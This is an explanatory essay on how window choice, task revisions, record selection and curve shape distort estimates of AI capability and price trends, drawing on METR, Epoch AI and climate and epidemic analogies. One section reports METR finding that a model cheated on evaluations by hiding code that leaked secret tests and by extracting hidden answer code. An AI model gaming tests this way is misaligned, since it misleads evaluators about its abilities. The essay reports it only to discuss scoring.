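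Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, showed how much the apparent significance of a low warming trend depended on how the period was chosen. If someone had picked one 14-year period at random, the chance of a trend as low as the observed one in the HadCRUT4 temperature record would have been under 2%. But the 43 years from 1972 to 2014 contain 30 overlapping periods of that length, and researchers had singled out this one because its trend was low. Rahmstorf and colleagues therefore simulated 10,000 records with steady warming at the earlier rate plus independent noise of the observed size. In 31% of them, at least one 14-year period had a trend as low as the observed one. For NASA's record, which covers the fast-warming Arctic better, the chance was under 10% for a random period and 73% for at least one period.

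They compare the mistake to a test for loaded dice. Two ones on the first throw are some evidence that the dice are loaded, but two ones somewhere in a long series of throws are not. The 31% is probably too low, because the simulation treated the 14-year length as fixed, although it was also chosen after the fact. After three record-hot years in a row, from 2014 to 2016, people asked whether warming was accelerating. Rahmstorf and colleagues applied the same standard to this opposite claim and found no statistical evidence for it in the data up to 2016.

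In *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, Santer and colleagues (2011) avoided picking a period by comparing all the observed trends of a given length with climate models, for lengths from 10 to 32 years. In their satellite data, the ratio of the warming signal to the noise was below 1 for ten-year trends and above 3.9 for 32-year trends. They concluded that identifying the human influence on the temperature of the lower atmosphere takes at least 17 years of data.

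The 17-year figure does not apply to AI. In the surface temperature record, a typical year's deviation equals six years of warming, whereas a typical error in the example series equals three and a half months of growth. A year or two of data is therefore enough to show that AI capabilities are growing. It is much harder to show that they are growing faster than before, and the dispute over the pause was about a similar change in the rate of warming. Failing to detect a change also does not prove that there was none. ClimateChangePost's *No slowdown, no acceleration* notes about the 2017 results that smaller changes in the warming trend could still be hidden in the noise.

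### METR's doubling times by start year

METR's January 2026 table reports doubling times for three start years, beside the values from its older set of tasks:

| Data from | Doubling time, new tasks | Doubling time, old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days, no interval | 195.8 days (162 to 223) |
| 2023 | 130.8 days (107 to 161) | 165.3 days (129 to 211) |
| 2024 | 88.6 days, no interval | 108.9 days, no interval |

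The fastest figure, which people are most likely to quote as the current pace, thus has no published interval in either column. The 196.5-day figure has none either. It comes from a series that combines old and new measurements, because METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them on the new tasks.

The intervals METR reports cover only part of the uncertainty. To calculate them, METR repeatedly resamples its task groups, individual tasks and the models' attempts, and refits the trend each time. The intervals show how far the doubling time might move with a different sample of tasks. They don't account for the choice of start year, or for how the trend would change if developers had released a few models earlier or later, or made them slightly stronger or weaker.

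The order of the estimates, rising from 1.9 to 2.8 to 4.1 doublings a year, is weak evidence of acceleration by itself. If the true trend were steady and the errors independent, each later start date would be equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, regardless of the previous change, so three windows would show two increases in a row a quarter of the time. The size of the increases, 0.9 and 1.3 doublings a year, matters more than their order, and a formal test for a breakpoint has to compare it with the scatter of the readings.

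The old tasks give the same order, at 1.9, 2.2 and 3.4 doublings a year. This agreement is little extra evidence, because the two columns share most of their models and tasks. The difference between the columns for 2023 also illustrates leverage, the strong effect that points near the ends of a window have on the fitted slope. When METR changed its tasks, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions near the start of that window fell by 57% and 35%, while the horizon of GPT-5, near the end, rose by 55%.

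### Two price trends

The measured rate of decline in AI model prices depends on the window at least as much as the measured growth rate of time horizons does. Across all its benchmarks and performance levels, Epoch AI found that prices fell by a median of 50-fold a year, or 200-fold using only data since January 2024. On a log scale, the rate rises by about a third, from 5.6 to 7.6 halvings a year, even though the yearly factor is four times as large. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls are recent and may not persist. Five of its price series start in 2024, and each has only four or five prices over seven to nine months.

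A single series from Epoch AI's data shows how unstable such rates are. It contains six successively lower prices for GPT-4's performance on GPQA Diamond, starting at $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and ending at $0.12 in December 2024. Least-squares fits to different parts of it give these annual rates:

| Window | Prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to December 2024 | 6 | 43-fold |
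| November 2023 to December 2024 | 5 | about 75-fold |
| March 2023 to May 2024 | 5 | about 75-fold |
| February 2024 to December 2024 | 4 | 25-fold |
| November 2023 to May 2024 | 4 | about 9,000-fold |

Most of the fall happened between February and May 2024, so a short window around those months gives an implausibly fast annual rate. Starting the window in 2024 gives a slower rate than the full series, whereas the same change makes Epoch AI's median faster.

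*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how prices change for AI models of constant quality, and whether the estimate shows prices rising or falling depends on the choice of window. The method compares prices within a moving span of months, keeps the change between the last two months of each span, and chains these monthly changes into an index. A longer span produces its first monthly change later, so the index starts later.

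Zhu applied this to the price of a completed task, which depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses. With a 7-month span, the index starts in September 2025 and rises at 120% a year. With a 13-month span, it starts in March 2026 and falls at 38% a year. Both 95% intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a rise or a fall in either case. In the first version of the paper, Zhu used the 7-month span to argue that the price of a task had stopped falling while the price of a token continued to fall. Zhu mentioned that the 13-month span reversed the comparison, but set that result aside because it rested on only five monthly changes. Zhu withdrew the claim in the revised version.

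The trend in price per token is better established, but its measured rate also depends on single months. The price fell 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Starting in February 2025 lowers the rate to 35%, and ending in August 2026 raises it to 52%. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the total fall, and the price did not fall in the last seven months.

### When a recent start date is justified

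A short window can be better when the process behind the data has changed, because older readings pull the estimate towards an outdated rate. Suppose the example series doubled once a year until two years ago and has doubled twice a year since. A four-year window would give 1.5 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.10, even though the series never grew at that rate. A two-year window would give the current rate of 2.0 on average, but with a larger standard error of 0.27.

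Even after the growth rate changes, including readings from before the change can give a better estimate of the current rate. The four-year estimate is off by half the change, but the two-year estimate has a larger random error. If the errors are independent, the two-year window gives the smaller typical error only when the growth rate changed by more than about half a doubling a year. Farmer and Lafond's technology forecasts, which improved with longer windows, are consistent with this.

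An analyst who starts the window at an apparent bend in the series needs a reason for that date other than the bend itself. The reason could be a documented change in how developers train models or in how someone collects the data, provided the analyst can date the change from other records. It should have led to the same start date even if the recent readings had been unremarkable. The case for the date is stronger if the analyst named it in advance, or if readings that arrived afterwards continued at the new rate.

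By this standard, METR's 2024 window has only partial support. Its start, 1 January, is a round date, which leaves less room to adjust the window to get a particular result than starting at a chosen model would. But the date doesn't mark a change in how developers built AI systems. Many people attribute faster progress to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so that explanation would justify a window starting then, which would contain even fewer models.

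*How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* notes that prices departed from a straight line around May 2024 and suggests that cheap open models may have forced developers to charge less for later proprietary ones. The mechanism is plausible, but the explanation has a similar weakness because its date comes from the same price chart it is meant to explain. Independent support would have to come from release dates and market shares showing that competition from open models became much stronger at about that time.

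Zhu's decision to leave out August 2026 has a better justification, though it also came after seeing the data. According to the August index, prices had fallen by about a third in one month, but the median price of the 203 models with data for both July and August had not changed. August was also the only month for which Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and this difference is a reason to distrust the August figure whichever way the index had moved. Before examining that figure, Zhu had set a rule that would have kept August in. The revised paper discloses this and reports the rate with and without August.

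## How the AI data points are made and revised

A change in how Zhu collected prices made the August 2026 figure suspect, and similar problems can affect every point in an AI capability series. Each time horizon depends on a choice of model, a set of tasks, an estimate of how long people need for each task, a rule for scoring the attempts and a date. Errors in any of these affect the growth rate only if they differ between the start and the end of the window. A modest change that affects only the newest models can therefore move the doubling time by months, even though a seemingly serious flaw in one model's horizon may leave it almost unchanged.

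### Errors that all models share

METR gives its models largely the same tasks, so a quirk of the tasks tends to raise or lower all the horizons together. On the log scale, the reading for model i is

log₂ yᵢ = log₂ hᵢ + c + eᵢ

where hᵢ is the true horizon, c is the error that all models share and eᵢ is the model's own error. Subtracting one model's reading from another's removes c. The least-squares slope removes it too, because the weights of the readings add up to zero. If a fraction ρ of the error variance is shared, the standard error of the slope shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a typical error of a factor of 1.45. With three quarters of the variance in common, the growth rate would be as precise as if each reading were off by a factor of only 1.2.

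The real gain may be smaller. In a reply to critics of its graph, METR claims only that the intervals for comparisons between models are a bit narrower than those for single models.

An error that varies with the model's capability distorts the measured growth rate, and the distortion is much larger over a short window than a long one. The measured horizon doubled about 13 times from GPT-2's 2 seconds to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, but only 2.4 times from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in early 2025 to the same 320 minutes. If METR had overestimated how long the longest tasks take humans by a factor of 1.5 and got the shorter ones right, it would have overstated the long-run growth rate by 5% and the growth rate during 2025 by about 32%. In its reply, METR expects errors of this kind to have little effect on the long-run doubling time, but concedes that they could distort the apparent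 acceleration in 2025.

The conversion from human time to machine difficulty can cause a similar error. Fithian found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are all almost equally hard for AI, so a steadily improving model would move quickly through that range and then slow down. METR's windows since 2023 and since 2024 both start in that range, with versions of GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-4o at about 5, so some of the fast growth in those windows may come from the conversion.

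### Frontier records

METR fits its trend only to models that beat every earlier model, and this rule favours lucky readings. Six readings of the example series at two-month intervals have true values of 8, 10, 13, 16, 20 and 25. Suppose a coin toss makes each reading either 1.5 times too high (heads) or 1.5 times too low (tails). If the tosses come up heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, heads, the readings are 12, 6.7, 8.5, 24, 13 and 38. Only 12, 24 and 38 are records, and all three are 1.5 times too high. The line through them still rises by exactly two doublings a year, because they are all too high by the same factor.

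Selecting records distorts the growth rate when the amount of luck in a record changes. More frequent releases cause such a change, since a new model then has more recent rivals to beat and needs a luckier reading to do so. The table shows the long-run averages for the example series if its errors follow a normal distribution:

| Models tested per year | Share that set a record | Records per year | Typical excess of a record |
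|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55% | 3.3 | 1.26 times |
| 12 | 36% | 4.3 | 1.43 times |
| 24 | 22% | 5.2 | 1.61 times |

If testing sped up from 6 models a year to 24 over one year, the records would rise by an extra 0.35 doublings. Measured growth that year would be 2.35 doublings instead of 2, and the measured doubling time would be 5.1 months instead of 6, even though the models were improving no faster than before.

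Restarting the list of records at the beginning of a window has a similar effect. The first model is a record by default, so its reading is right on average, but the records that follow are soon about 1.26 times too high.

These figures overstate the problem for METR's data in one respect, because they treat all the scatter as luck. A model that beats its predecessors because it really is better belongs in a frontier trend. Shared errors also don't matter here, since they raise the old record and the new reading alike. But the rule can include or exclude a model based on a very small difference, such as whether it is just below the frontier or 10% above the previous best. The METR reply warns that it makes little sense to care about that difference.

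Progress at the frontier also comes in steps. If the best available model became four times as capable every 1 January and nothing changed in between, the average growth rate would be two doublings a year. A 14-month window starting in December would contain two of these jumps and show 3.4 doublings a year. An 11-month window from February to December would show no growth.

It can be hard to tell whether a recent rise is a one-time jump or a steeper slope. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's own capability index. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum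 user dprkay replotted the scores and found that they also fit a jump at the arrival of Mythos, a new and larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Growth is faster on both readings, but a forecaster who mistakes part of a one-time jump for slope will wrongly project that part to recur every year.

### Few long tasks

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people 8 hours or more. METR has measured human times for only 5 of those 31, and the other 26 times are estimates. These long tasks hardly affect the result for a model with a ten-minute horizon, but they largely determine it for the newest models.

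Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured by March 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR left them out, its horizon fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%.

The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5's success rates were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, and Opus 4.6's were 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Training on the public tasks could explain such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks. All five RE-Bench tasks in the suite are public, so leaving out the public tasks also changes the kind of work being tested. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

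The shape of the fitted curve also introduces error. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them flatten the fitted curve. A flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

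Noise in the human times probably inflates the longest horizons as well. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, because errors that lengthen a task's time also make it more likely to rank among the longest. METR tried to correct for this by adding artificial noise, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5 but cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by roughly a third. It is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

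To see how much these choices matter in a short window, suppose Opus 4.6 supplied the last of six readings in a one-year window, and that its standard horizon lay exactly on a trend that doubles every six months:

| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | 6.0 months |
| Every task under 15 minutes solved | 9 h | 7.0 months |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 7.8 months |
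| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 8.1 months |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min | 10.3 months |

METR's interval for the model covers most such alternatives, and METR still thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. But almost all of these changes lower the estimates of recent horizons and recent growth.

### The revisions of January and March 2026

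The January suite was a revision of an older one with 170 tasks. METR removed 15 of these, changed the definition or the human time of another 53, and left 102 unchanged. It also added 73 tasks.

On METR's new suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because the horizons at both ends of the trend changed. The horizon of GPT-4's March 2023 version fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The ratio between the two horizons grew from 54 to 91. The growth rate rose by 26%, although METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid, which is the percentage fall in the doubling time.

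METR also moved its tests to different software at the same time. On the old tasks, this change raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered GPT-4o's from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, although part of such differences is due to chance in the new runs. On the new tasks, three models scored almost the same with either software. METR attributes most of the revision to the change in tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

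METR's new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 lies inside the interval for its old estimate. This is weaker support for the old estimate than it seems, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept most of the old tasks.

In the revision, METR only remeasured models it had tested before, so the update was evidence about how to measure those models and added no data on what developers had achieved since. Some readers still treated it as news about AI progress. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the faster estimates the most relevant part of the update and put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

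About a month later, on 3 March, METR corrected a mistake that had also made the trend look steeper. Its fitting procedure penalized β, the steepness of each model's success curve, and so made every curve slightly too flat. This tended to lengthen the horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, which steepened the trend. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or 0.32 of a doubling. A horizon published in February can be compared with one published in April only if both come from the same version of the analysis.

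The ECI can be revised in this way too. Because Epoch AI fits all its scores together, adding a benchmark can change the scores of models released years ago.

### How to score a model that cheats

An automatic test checks whether the final result is right, but a capable model may pass without doing the task. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

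METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends on how it treats attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is 11.3 hours if METR counts them as failures, 71 hours if it leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. None of these options is clearly right. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the tasks honestly if the shortcuts had been closed. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it could not.

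The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, more than two years of growth in the example series. If such a reading were the last of twelve in a two-year window, the choice of scoring rule alone would change the estimated growth rate by almost one doubling a year. Earlier models cheated less, so the error does not cancel between models. METR believes that the prompts and the surrounding software can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the test setup could change the trend again.

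### Ceilings, gaps and release dates

Only the lowest of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol is within the range the suite can measure reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model solves nearly every task, its results give only a lower bound on its horizon, because a horizon of 20 hours or 200 would likely produce the same results.

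Treating a lower bound as an ordinary reading makes growth look slower. Suppose a test of the example series cannot measure anything above 16, so the six readings become 8, 10, 13, 16, 16 and 16. The fitted growth rate falls from 2 doublings a year to 1.26, and the doubling time rises from 6 months to 9.5. Dropping every reading above the ceiling also biases the slope downwards, because near the ceiling it removes readings that erred high and keeps those that erred low. Extrapolating beyond the ceiling avoids both errors, but the result depends heavily on the fitted curve, as it did for Opus 4.6.

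The series also has gaps. METR tests models when it has the capacity, gives priority to evaluations that inform risk assessments, and tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It added seven models between February and May 2026 and none over the rest of the summer. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) based its capability tests on five separate tasks, including a contest in training a small language model on a limited budget. Such results may be more informative about a strong model than another lower bound would be, but nobody can place them on the old trend line.

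METR's November update added much longer tasks, which raised the limit on what the suite can measure. According to Newsroom America, the human times for these tasks are estimates, so the new suite relies even more on estimated times, which were already a weakness of the old one. Some of the new tasks also test judgement. When models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

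The horizontal position of each point can be wrong too. METR plots models by release date, but developers finish and use them earlier. A constant delay moves the whole line sideways without changing its slope. But if the delay shrinks from four months to one during a year in which a developer achieves two doublings, the public sees both in nine months, a rate of about 2.7 a year. If the delay grows from one month to four, the public sees them over 15 months, a rate of 1.6 a year.

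Unreleased models can fill in the missing months, but adding them only at the recent end raises the end of the trend relative to its start. The series in METR's assessment of Anthropic includes three internal models stronger than any public one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports that recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. He thinks the public models alone were consistent with a single step at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. dprkay notes that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. For those two, at least, it makes little difference whether the series uses the internal or public versions.

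### The dispute over METR's graph

The most thorough criticism of METR's data concerns its measurements of how long people take to complete the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR timed only about three people per task, found most of them through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour. METR offered bonuses for speed, but Witkin argues that most participants still earned more by working slowly. In a separate comparison, engineers working on their own code were 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors. Witkin concludes that the graph cannot be salvaged.

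Most of these objections apply to the length of the horizons rather than their growth rate. If people who knew the code would be ten times faster on every task, all the horizons would be ten times shorter and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin anticipates this reply and argues that the errors are not equal across tasks. Specialists might save little time on a one-minute task and a great deal on a five-hour one. If they still needed one minute for the first but only one hour for the second, the distance between the two tasks would shrink from 8.2 doublings to 5.9, and measured growth over that range would be 28% slower.

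The argument is sound, but some evidence suggests the opposite effect. Witkin also quotes METR's finding that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead inflates short tasks most, so removing it would lengthen the scale and make growth look faster. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Witkin is also right that METR's intervals treat the human times as exact, but probably wrong that including their uncertainty would make the intervals enormous. When ErnestScribbler included it, the horizon intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47% but hardly changed the doubling time. An error that varies with task length remains possible, and METR could largely settle the matter by timing specialists on the 26 long tasks that have only estimated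 times.

Witkin's other main worry is that models may have seen the answers in training. Of the 35 task families he could identify in the original suite, 11 had public solutions. METR compared public and private tasks and found that most models' horizons barely changed without the public ones, which suggests that exposure to the answers did not drive the overall trend. Opus 4.6 is the exception, which matters in a short window because it is one of the newest models.

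Naam, another critic, calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long. A large gap in length is unsurprising, because METR has always said that its tasks are tidier than real work. Naam also claims that OpenAI's real-task horizon grows far more slowly, which is a more serious criticism.

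OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to these four percentages gives rough estimates of the agents' time horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a rate at which doubling would take more than a year and a half. The 80% horizon grew more slowly because the agents' success came to depend less on task length, which flattened the curve.

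Naam's slow growth is therefore compatible with rapid growth at 50% success, and the choice of success rate matters more in these data than any error in METR's human times. With only two ranges of task length and seven months of data, neither growth rate is precise. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because researchers who trust their agents more are likely to give them harder work.

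## Why a short window cannot identify the shape of the curve

All the growth rates so far assume that the trend is a straight line on the log scale, but a short window gives little evidence for that assumption. Over a year or two, readings from an exponential trend can look the same as those from curves that lead to very different forecasts, such as linear growth, superexponential growth (whose doubling time keeps shrinking) or a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling).

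### Exponential or linear

In half a year the example series doubles from 8 to 16. Halfway through, it is at 11.3, while a straight line between the same two values would be at 12. The largest relative gap between the two is about 6%, but each reading is typically off by a factor of 1.5. Even with the best arrangement for detecting the gap, which puts half the readings in the middle of the window and a quarter at each end, an analyst would need about 750 readings in those six months for the gap to reach two standard errors.

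A longer window separates the two curves quickly:

| Doublings in the window | Length in the example series | Largest ratio of line to exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1 year | 1.26 |
| 4 | 2 years | 2.4 |
| 8 | 4 years | 17 |

METR's full record covers more than twelve doublings, so a straight line in minutes clearly does not fit it. But the record for 2025 alone covers only 2.4 doublings, and over that range a straight line and an exponential differ by a factor of at most 1.4, which is about the typical error of a single horizon estimate.

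### Logistic curves

In a logistic curve, growth slows as the quantity approaches its ceiling. If r is the initial growth rate and f is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, then

growth rate = r × (1 − f)

At 1% of the ceiling, the curve is practically exponential. At 10%, the percentage growth rate has fallen by a tenth, and at 50% it has fallen by half. The halfway point is the inflection point, where the monthly increase stops growing.

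The level of the curve changes even less than its growth rate at first. The ratio f/(1 − f) grows exactly exponentially, so a logistic curve at 10% of its ceiling lies 10% below the exponential on which it started. Suppose the example series is really logistic and an analyst has the latest four years of it, or 24 readings:

| Share of ceiling reached | Current growth rate (doublings a year) | Shortfall from the exponential | Bend, in standard errors |
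|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 50% | 1.2 |

The last column assumes that the errors are independent and that the analyst knows exactly what kind of bend to look for. A bend usually has to reach about two standard errors to count as evidence. At 10% of the ceiling, the bend is far too small to meet that threshold, and the fitted growth rate would average 1.97 instead of 2, with a standard error of 0.10. Even at the inflection point, the test would miss the bend about four times in five.

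The forecast fails soon afterwards. The series grows from 10% of the ceiling to 50% in only 19 months. Extending the exponential from the same starting level gives 2.5 times the true value after two years and about 7 times the true value after three.

### Superexponential growth

Growth with a shrinking doubling time is just as hard to recognise early on. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before: 5.4 months, 4.9 months and so on. These times add up to 60 months, so the formula reaches infinity after five years. Real quantities don't become infinite, although an AI system that could complete every task people can, however long, would have no finite time horizon.

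During the first year, this series stays within 4% of an ordinary exponential drawn between its endpoints. With the readings and noise of the example series, the bend is 0.1 standard errors after one year and 0.6 after two, and reaches about two only after three years. By then the doubling time has fallen to 2.5 months, and the formula breaks down two years later.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

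Noise is only part of the difficulty with logistic curves. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data on sigmoids, or S-shaped curves, reveal a lot about the initial growth rate but very little about whatever will eventually slow it. The paper describes a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. With such curves, even infinitely many perfect readings below 50 could not distinguish a ceiling of 100 from a ceiling of 1,000.

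If we assume the trend is logistic, three perfect readings determine the whole curve, because a logistic curve starts slowing at once and follows a fixed formula. But the estimate of the ceiling then depends on that formula, and it is unreliable if the real process slows down in some other way. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in populations with different immunity and incubation periods. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply, so any forecast based only on the earlier counts would have had to be the same for both.

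They also tested the easier case, in which the curve really is logistic. They drew five slightly noisy readings from before the inflection point of a curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true initial growth rate. These averages overstate the method's accuracy, because they had assumed in advance that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

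When analysts fit logistic curves to a series that is still growing, they tend to err in the same direction, placing the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In a simulated epidemic, the predicted turning point moved later as the forecast date advanced, until the real one arrived. Similarly, in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have announced an imminent peak ever since while production kept rising. A July 2020 forecast predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October, with 14 million infections in total. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times as high.

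They advise treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow early. Knowledge from outside the series helps much more. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are in the population, and that limit does not depend on the case counts.

### The turning point of an epidemic

Even after a curve visibly bends, we may be able to infer little about its shape, as Spain's first COVID-19 wave shows. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard epidemic model, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead, and adds a group confined at home. People enter this group at one rate and leave it at another. Those who leave have essential jobs or break the rules.

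In this model, a lockdown always bends the curve of infections on a log scale. Infections then peak and decline if confinement is strict enough, but if it falls just short, they settle into slower exponential growth. The two curves can look alike for weeks, so the bend doesn't show that the lockdown is succeeding.

The researchers fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after schools closed. The model fitted the past data well, but of the parameter values compatible with those data, 26% led to a peak and 74% only to slower growth. Infections peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not show whether the original measures would have been enough.

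Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues generated complete, error-free case numbers from their own model and fitted it to the growing phase, but the predictions still varied widely. With the parameters they used, cases double every 1.7 days before the lockdown and eventually about once a month. If people left confinement at 0.3% a day instead of 0.7%, the epidemic would peak and die out. A small error in that rate can therefore change the forecast from continued growth to decline. Even three weeks after the peak, the predicted dates for the end of the wave still spanned about three months.

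### A plateau in AI capabilities?

The same problem underlies a dispute about METR's time horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (released in November 2025). The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, so on this fit, growth in minutes had already begun to slow when the last model was released. METR had reported that its own logistic fits put the inflection far in the future.

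A likely reason for the disagreement is that the two fits use different scales. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence. A curve that assigns GPT-2 one minute instead of two seconds is wrong by a factor of 30 but adds only about 1 to the sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds almost 190. The fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last year or so of data, and over so short a period a logistic curve near its inflection, a straight line and an exponential are hard to tell apart.

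The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential 340, equivalent to typical misses of 5 and 18 minutes. But METR did not choose its line to minimise that error, and the logistic curve has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they scored the curves on the same data they had fitted. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative, not as a rigorous forecast.

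Later models nevertheless provide a test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best horizons in mid-2025 were about two hours, so the fitted curve should level off at around four. On METR's older suite, which was used for the fit, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes, which is too close to four hours to prove anything by itself. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 11.3 hours even when METR counted every attempt with cheating as a failure. The change of suite and other measurement problems make these figures uncertain, but two models at nearly three times the ceiling are strong evidence against a plateau at four hours, though not against one at 100 or 1,000 hours.

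Ge and colleagues also offer a more interesting model, in which two technologies multiply each other:

time horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes mainly from larger models and more data, while reasoning ability counts only for reasoning models. Each follows its own logistic curve. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. It predicts that overall progress will then level off unless there is another breakthrough.

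The idea that one technology takes over as another runs out is reasonable, and Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves keeps growing rapidly until the last of them levels off. But the data ended more than six months before the predicted inflection for reasoning, and early data cannot determine when an inflection will occur. Continued growth would not refute the general idea, since its supporters could attribute the growth to a third technology. To make the idea testable, they would have to specify in advance what counts as a new breakthrough.

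### Four curves that fit equally well

The Bayesian reanalysis that gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, posted on LessWrong in February 2026, also compared four curves for how the models' ability changed over time. One makes the time horizon grow exponentially, two make it grow superexponentially, and the fourth makes it level off.

All four curves predicted the models' successes and failures almost equally well, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result) practically identical at 0.067. But their forecasts were very different. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three all did. For a horizon of 125 years, a milestone that some forecasters associate with fully automated coding, the exponential curve gave a date about 1.7 years later than an equal mix of the two superexponential ones. The choice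 among the four therefore depends mostly on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

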